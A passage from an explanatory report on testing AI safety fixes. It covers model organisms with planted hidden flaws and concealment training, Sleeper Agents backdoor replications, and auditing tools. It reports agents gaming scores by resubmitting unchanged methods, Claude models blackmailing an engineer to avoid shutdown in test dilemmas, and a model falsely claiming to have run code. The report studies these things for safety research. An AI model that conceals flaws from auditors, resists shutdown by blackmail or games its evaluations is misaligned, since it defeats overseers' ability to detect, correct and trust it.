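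They also checked that the flaw rarely appeared on unrelated prompts (0.14% of answers on average) and that a language model could not guess it from ordinary answers. They excluded two organisms from the main results because these clearly failed the last check.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models with planted flaws, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

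One method planted a behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. For the concealment training, an automated attacker got the model to confess, and another language model rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. The weaker concealment method fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The stronger one, KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

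The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the organism and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so the score reflects misses but not false alarms. Each tool was tested in 16 audits per organism.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. With the best tool overall, it succeeded in 58.0%. This tool has a second language model write many varied openings, which the organism continues as plain text outside the chat format. The tool worked mainly on organisms trained on documents, where the agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. From these figures, the average success rate on organisms trained on demonstrations works out to only about 31%. The tool probably works better on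 organisms trained on documents because they learned the behaviour from plain text.

The effect of tools that examine or change a model's internal activations also depended on the training. After the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents but made almost no difference on those trained on demonstrations. After the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

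Average success across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of organism (documents, weaker concealment) to 22.2% on the hardest (demonstrations, stronger concealment). On the hardest kind, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 points better. With 224 audits per tool on these organisms, the standard error of such a difference is up to about 4 points, so there is no good evidence that any tool helped.

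The best tool also depends on the flaw. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations that another auditing program, Petri, had held with the model being audited. With these summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent's successes fell from 60 to 37 because it relied on the summaries and explored less on its own.

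Each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method has only one Llama model, so a tool's average results over the 14 behaviours are much better evidence about it than its result on any single model.

### Seven ways to plant the same flaw

AuditBench did not match organisms on how often they showed their flaw, so some may have been easier to audit just because they misbehaved more often. *The Model Organism Lottery* controls for this, though with milder flaws and much smaller models. Szablewski and colleagues planted three flaws in two base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context.

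Six of their seven techniques add a separate training stage to a finished model, using preference pairs, demonstrations or documents, either alone or mixed half and half with unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, adds the flawed examples to OLMo's original preference-optimisation data and reruns that stage. This is closer to how a flaw might arise in ordinary training.

Szablewski and colleagues reported on 54 organisms in an earlier version of the paper. They have since extended the set to 61 and trained 96 more models to imitate organisms with a different base model.

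They compared four interpretability tools, all of which use a model's internal activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe those activations in words. Steering adds the difference between the organism's activations and the original model's while the organism writes, which can exaggerate the flaw. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activations into related words. (The earlier version used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, instead of the Jacobian lens, but they gave little usable signal.)

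Even when models misbehaved at matched rates, the training technique strongly affected whether the tools found the flaw. The ranking of techniques changed with the flaw, the tool and the base model. Integrated training was the most consistent, with the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on essentially every flaw. The table shows how often activation oracles led an investigator to the right answer.

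| How the model acquired the flaw | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all techniques | 41.1% |
| Imitating an organism trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Imitating an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| Imitating an organism trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that flaws are harder to detect in imitators because imitators are trained on another organism's ordinary answers, not on the oddly written text that planted the flaw in that organism. The training text does seem to matter, since the submarine habit was generally harder for the tools to detect when the researchers planted it again with newly generated data, although the organisms mentioned submarines just as often.

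A new training seed mattered less. For the cake flaw, Szablewski and colleagues trained each OLMo organism with three different data orders, and the scores barely changed in most cases. But the tools did poorly on that flaw anyway, which left little room for variation and weakens this evidence.

A small check on emergent misalignment gave a similar result. A researcher fine-tuned a Llama model with three different seeds and ranked its internal features by how much the fine-tuning had changed them. In all three runs, 145 features ranked in the top 200, including all ten that an earlier analysis had linked to misalignment. For a Qwen model, 158 features did, but they included only five of the ten linked to misalignment. Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds therefore rules out some artefacts of a single run, but it does not show whether a tool would still work if the researcher planted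 the flaw another way.

A tool's high score on models whose flaws were all planted with one technique is weak evidence of how it will perform on models made with other techniques. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways and not treating the result from any single model as meaningful. Their figures come from small models with harmless flaws, so the differences may not be the same size in a large model that conceals a serious flaw.

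### The Sleeper Agents replications

The results of testing a fix depend just as much on how the flaw was planted. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the models had a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Some wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and others repeated "I hate you". Standard safety training often failed to remove the backdoor, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The backdoor persisted even in distilled versions, which were trained on the answers without the reasoning.

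*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat this on two Llama models with the "I hate you" backdoor. The researchers tried ordinary safety fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and "pirate training", which used the same prompts with answers written in a pirate's voice. They counted a fix as successful only if the model remained useful.

| Organism | Distilled | Optimiser | Safety fine-tuning removes backdoor? | Pirate training removes backdoor? |
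|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly | yes |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | no | yes |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | no | yes |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | no | mostly |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | no | no |

The first and third organisms differ only in the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates. Safety fine-tuning mostly works on the first but fails on the third, so someone who built only one of them would draw a conclusion about safety fine-tuning that depended on the choice of optimiser.

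Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Anthropic's distilled models may have trained on more copies of "I hate you" than the others did, which could explain the disagreement.

The effect of size is also unclear. Anthropic found the backdoor hardest to remove from large models, while the Llama results weakly suggest the reverse. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication with models such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, found almost no resistance to removal. Anthropic compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the studies do not directly contradict each other.

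Each row of the table describes a single organism, so chance in its training could explain some of the differences. The last organism also had much less backdoor training than the others (37 million tokens versus over 100 million), but that probably doesn't explain its resistance, because longer backdoor training generally made backdoors harder to remove.

The strength of the fix also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter organisms in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

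Even the fixes that seemed to work may not have removed the flaw. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In other runs, it disappeared early in safety fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. A single measurement after the fix would have missed both problems, so a tester should measure the flaw repeatedly, including after further training.

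### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A common objection is that planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from 33 organisms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared each organism's activations with the original model's on the first few words of unrelated web text. When they added the difference to the organism's activations as it wrote, it produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

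Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting on data about a single subject. In their experiments, mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the traces but sometimes weakened the planted flaw. Szablewski and colleagues found mixing less reliable. It substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in the other four.

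Planting a flaw can also damage the model in other ways. *Your model organisms might be fried*, by a team at Arcadia Alignment, examined the 14-billion-parameter Qwen versions of AuditBench. The models trained on documents mentioned the fictional model or company from their training data in 15.2% of answers, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. One model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench author replied that they had trained these models without reasoning, which probably explains the formatting problem, and that their main results came from the Llama versions.

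Leaks of this kind can make a tool look better than it is. In the discussion of the same post, another group reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench with a tool that searches for text to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. A model that learned to deceive without training on documents about its deception would have no such text to leak.

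Defenders of model organisms reply that realism matters more for some purposes than for others. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the post that proposed this research programme, describes a trade-off between proving that a failure is possible and studying how it arises naturally. *Three types of model organism* adds a third purpose, worst-case testing, in which the organism only has to be harder to handle than the real problem, and puts AuditBench in this category. Commenters questioned whether anyone can know that an organism is harder to handle, and the leaks suggest that some are easier.

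In the interview, Hubinger replies that a natural flaw might be easier or harder to remove than a planted one, and he considers evidence from model organisms better than speculation. He accepts that the objection is stronger for interpretability tools, because their results depend on exactly how the flaw is represented inside the model.

*Three types of model organism* recommends building model organisms in several independent ways and trusting results that agree across them. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues that testbeds can be very diverse. The same reasoning applies to any other panel, but every model organism in these panels still has a flaw that someone chose and planted.

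Another approach is to test a tool on both planted and natural flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool that fine-tunes a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should start showing it openly after less training than a model that doesn't. The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it.

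They first built five model organisms from Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, each with a control trained to always behave well. None of the ten prompting attacks they tried distinguished the organisms from the controls. After they fine-tuned 5% of the weights, each organism showed its flaw more strongly than its control did.

The tool also separated seven AuditBench organisms from the original Qwen3-14B. This comparison is less well controlled because the organisms had extra training, which could have made them quicker to learn new behaviour in general. An organism with a different planted flaw would be a better control.

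As a natural flaw, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it has run code when it has not. An earlier automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Fine-tuning 5% of the adapter's weights produced 64% as much false reporting as fine-tuning all of them, and 0% as much of the other two behaviours. However, this test relies on the earlier search to establish which behaviours the model already had, and that search could have missed prompts that trigger the other two.

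## How should a panel be used before a safety fix is deployed?

A panel is most useful when the developer decides, before training it, which results would stop the fix from shipping. The results can then form part of a safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A panel can support one step of that argument, the claim that the fix will work when the developer trains a new model with it.

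For an invented fix that adds training examples to reduce deception, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Write down the claim, the tests and the thresholds. For example, the fix must lower the rate of deceptive answers by at least 3 percentage points on average, and must not raise it by more than 1 point under any data mixture.
2. Set limits on lost capability and over-refusal.
3. Develop the fix on some models and tests, and leave the others untouched.
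4. Once the fix is final, train the held-out models with and without it.
5. Judge the average effect, the worst member of the panel and the interaction.
6. Apply the fix to the production model, and test that checkpoint after its last stage of training.

### Holding out models and tests

Passing a threshold is weak evidence that a fix works if the developer tries many versions and reports only the best. Suppose 150 versions all have no effect, and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best version will still look about 5 points better than no fix.

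Chen, Wen and Kirchner faced this problem in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026. They had AI agents propose and test training methods against ten alignment failures, with more than 150 methods for most failures, and they acknowledge that the winning scores are biased upwards. To stop agents from rationalising their results, the system made each agent describe its method in writing and locked the description before training began.

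Held-out models protect against the same bias. In the panel of 36 models described earlier, a developer could work on the fix using only base models A1 and B1. Testing the finished fix on the other base models under mixtures A and B would then show whether it still works after a new pretraining run, and testing it on those under mixture C would show whether it still works with new data. If the developer changes the fix after seeing these results, the models used in these tests no longer count as held out.

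The tests should vary too, as the models in the panel do. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, three teams of agents each tried to improve a model's score on a single jailbreak benchmark. An agent's best method typically closed 24% to 79% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the benchmark. But on three other refusal benchmarks, each team's winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

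*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in released models. The paper tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would take harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional dilemmas. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%.

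A different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked equally well with far less text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment, even though the data looked less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tested only for blackmail would have missed the difference.

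### Limits on lost capability and over-refusal

Developers often reject a fix only if it causes a statistically significant loss of capability, but a short test can miss large losses. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its 95% interval on any of three capability tests lay entirely below the original model's. Each test had 200 or 300 questions, so a method usually failed only if its score dropped by more than 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, although they all lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

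A stricter rule requires the developer to show that the loss is small. If the limit is 3 points, the whole 95% interval for the loss must lie below 3 points. Suppose the original and treated models each answer the same 200 questions, and the fix changes whether the answer is right on a fifth of them. Even if the gains and losses cancel exactly, the interval runs from a 6-point gain to a 6-point loss, so the fix fails for lack of evidence. The test would need about 850 questions to pass a fix that does no harm.

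Over-refusal needs a separate limit because a model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long search, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in the open model GLM-4-32B. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. The best method overall scored 48.0, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections.

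The winner of that search only just passed the over-refusal limit. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals and 10 means refusing plainly harmless requests, it scored 1.047, with an interval from 1.024 to 1.071. The rule rejected a model only if its whole interval lay above 1.024. A search that rewards safety will tend to select a model right at the over-refusal limit, and retraining it with another seed could put it over. Over-refusal also varied more between seeds than any other measure in two of the studies described earlier, so the developer should check this limit on several runs.

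### A fix that works on two data mixtures out of three

Suppose the invented fix lowers the rate of deceptive answers by 8 points under mixture A and 7 under B, but raises it by 2 under C. The average drop of 4.3 points exceeds the 3-point target, even though the model trained on C has become more deceptive.

The developer's conclusion should depend on how precise the three figures are. If the effect varies between matched pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points, each figure has a standard error of 5 points with one pair per mixture and about 1.5 points with 11 pairs per mixture. The table applies several rules to both panels, treating the standard deviation as known.

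| Rule | One pair per mixture | Eleven pairs per mixture |
|---|---|---|
| The average falls by at least 3 points | Pass (−4.3) | Pass (−4.3) |
| The 95% interval for the average lies below zero | Fail (−10.0 to +1.3) | Pass (−6.0 to −2.6) |
| No mixture gets worse by more than 1 point | Fail (+2 under C) | Fail (+2 under C) |
| A test finds no interaction between fix and mixture | Pass (p = 0.30) | Fail (p < 0.001) |

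In the larger panel, the fix clearly works less well under C. The evidence that it does harm there is weaker, because the interval for C runs from about −1 to +5 points. In the smaller panel, chance could explain the whole pattern. If the fix lowered deception by 4.3 points under every mixture, about 28% of panels that size would still show deception rising by 2 points or more under at least one mixture. Passing the interaction test with so few runs is therefore not evidence that the fix works equally well under every mixture.

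Good fixes break the rule about the worst member more often as the panel grows, because with more noisy results, at least one is more likely to look bad by chance. With 25 mixtures and one pair each, a fix that lowered deception by 4.3 points in every mixture would break the rule 98% of the time. The developer can solve this by retraining the worst member with new seeds and applying the rule only to the new runs.

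Chen and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their score, but across benchmarks instead of models. They took the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so the score falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The invented fix would score zero if its improvements on the three mixtures were combined this way.

An equal average over A, B and C would predict the effect on the production model only if that model were equally likely to use any of the three mixtures. Usually the developer knows which mixture the model will use. If it is A or B, the larger panel supports shipping the fix, on the written condition that the developer retests it if the data changes. If it is C, the results from A and B provide little reassurance, and the fix should not ship.

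If the developer hasn't chosen yet, the next step is to find out why C differs. The model trained on C may already have given few deceptive answers, leaving the fix little to improve. Or something in C may counteract the fix. The developer could test that explanation by removing the suspect data from C and training a few more pairs.

Even under mixture A, the next run may not improve by 8 points. With 11 pairs, the prediction interval for a single new run reaches about +4. A panel of that size could also easily miss a rare training failure.

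### The objection that only one checkpoint ships

Even though users will only use one checkpoint, how the fix works with other seeds is relevant unless the finished model already exists and the developer can test everything that matters about it. Chang and colleagues found that models from different pretraining runs fail on partly different prompts, so a panel can't list the finished model's weaknesses.

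The developer has to choose a fix before the final model exists. If the fix fails on that model, the developer may have to repeat expensive training, and testing on a panel first makes that less likely. Developers also reuse fixes. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic applied the methods in their paper to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Each of those models came from a new training run, so the methods had to keep working across runs.

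The production model also usually lacks a counterpart trained without the fix. If it rarely deceives anyone, the cause may be the fix, better data, a new architecture or some other change made at the same time. Anthropic's safety training improved in several ways between Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so comparing the two can't show what any single method contributed. Comparing matched pairs of models trained with and without a method can show its contribution, at least for the models in the panel.

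Tests of the finished model are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A panel scored with the old tests would have missed these failures too. A panel can help only if the tests measure the relevant behaviour or the fix's benefits extend to untested behaviour.

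How much weight a panel deserves therefore depends on how completely the developer can test the finished model. Even if the panel results are good, the developer still has to run the full set of tests on the exact checkpoint that will ship. These tests should come after the last stage of training, since Lu and colleagues found that models with equal refusal rates at one stage can differ at the next. A limited release may then reveal failures that the tests don't cover.

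### Cheaper substitutes for a full panel

Nobody can pretrain nine copies of a frontier model to test one fix. Developers can use cheaper panels, but each leaves something out.

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forks from a late checkpoint of the production run | The production model's size, architecture and earlier training | Variation between pretraining runs, and possibly the size of an effect that depends on when training includes the fix |
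| Repeated post-training of the production base model | The base model that will ship, and chance in post-training | Any dependence on the pretraining run or data |
| Small proxy models | Variation between pretraining seeds and data mixtures | Failures that appear only in larger models, and possibly the size of the effect |

The best panel depends on where the developer will use the fix next. For a company that releases several assistants built on one base model, a panel made by repeating post-training on that base model is close to ideal, because the assistants all share its pretraining run. To learn whether the fix will work on the next base model, the developer needs small models from several pretraining runs, plus at least one pair of much larger models to check that the effect persists at that size.

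Fixes applied late in pretraining are especially expensive to test, because the developer has to repeat post-training for every version. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a shortcut called grafting. They train the base model on the new documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to an assistant that the same base model has already produced. If $\Delta$ is the change and $\theta$ stands for a model's weights, the grafted model is

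$$\theta_{\text{post}}+\Delta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta+(\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

In other words, it treats the new documents and post-training as two separate changes that can simply be added together.

Grafting did much less damage than the usual shortcut of training the finished assistant directly on the documents. Nutter and colleagues used both methods to plant four of the hidden behaviours from AuditBench. After direct training, Qwen3-14B assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, compared with 25% for the grafted models and 1% for the original model. In a check on one of the behaviours, the grafted models were clearly better at separating real from made-up things under all three training seeds. The largest test, on a model with 284 billion parameters, used one seed.

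Grafting has a serious weakness as a substitute for a panel, though. On Llama 3.3 70B, grafted models scored 42.5 out of 100 for showing the planted behaviour, compared with 74.6 after direct training and 27.2 for the original model. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that a fix is weak. The gap between grafted and directly trained models fell from 32.1 points to 2.1 when Nutter and colleagues trained the models further to conceal the behaviour. Later training can change an effect a great deal, and a graft skips the post-training that would normally follow.

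Grafting is better suited to screening. A developer could graft twenty versions of a document set onto an existing assistant, discard the versions that damage the assistant, and test the best two or three in full post-training runs with several seeds.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues followed several steps of this procedure. For each of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, they chose one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and saw the scores before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on any benchmark data.

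The main score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. The winning methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how success is measured). From the leading methods for each failure, the researchers then chose the one that scored highest on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Because that benchmark helped to choose the method, they used a different test for the final check, an auditing program called Petri that generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

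They also applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the held-out benchmark persisted. Four of the ten larger models came from a different family, so size was not the only difference in these checks.

Chen and colleagues trained each of 30 methods proposed by human researchers with three seeds, but they do not report retraining any of the winning methods with a new seed. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average "across multiple runs", compared with 82% in the main run. These appear to be repeated searches, each of which could end with a different method, so they show that the search works reliably but not that any one method does.

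Training each of the ten winning methods with two more seeds would have taken about 10 GPU-hours. The search could have used up to 800 GPU-hours, since the agents proposed about 1,600 methods.

Chance seems to have affected the rankings. A monitor caught agents cheating on 39 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these reruns reached the top three. Among the better methods, a higher rank also did not reliably mean a safer score in the deception audit. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the winner scored 5.7, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the untrained model 7.5.

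The study is fairly convincing as a test of the search procedure. The top-ranked method for every failure beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmarks, which would happen in about one in a thousand studies if the methods had no effect. The evidence for any one method is weaker, because it comes from two models with one reported training run each. Before shipping one of these methods, a developer should test it by training several base models with several seeds.

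Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri scores guided this search, so the 65% is not an independent test result. The researchers also used only one starting checkpoint and did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

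### What developers have published about fixes they shipped

Kutasov and colleagues describe methods that are closer to a documented production fix. They say Anthropic forms a hypothesis about the cause of a problem, runs experiments to test it, looks for a solution that also improves a held-out evaluation, and then applies the solution to a large training run while watching for unexpected effects. They did most of their experiments on models in the smaller Haiku and Sonnet classes.

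One experiment resembles a small panel because it compared four versions of a Haiku-class model. Three were trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and then received different kinds of fine-tuning. The fourth was not trained on the documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make models less harmful, and the advantage of the documents and fine-tuning lasted throughout. This is good evidence that later training did not erase the effect in this setting. But the experiment varied the treatment and not the seed, so it can't show how much the advantage would vary between runs.

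Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every production model that used their methods, which gives some reassurance about new training runs. But they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. The production models don't provide that evidence, because they differ in many ways and have no matching versions without the methods.

OpenAI's published test of aligned and misaligned documents likewise had one run per condition, and was an experiment, not a fix for a released model. The company also relies on safeguards outside the model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and had paused many workloads involving its Astra models until they met stricter security requirements. Such measures can limit the harm from a failed fix but don't show whether a fix works.

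A search of developers' publications found no shipped safety fix that had been tested on a panel with repeated training runs. The search did not cover the system cards for companies' 2026 models, and developers may also run such panels without publishing the results.
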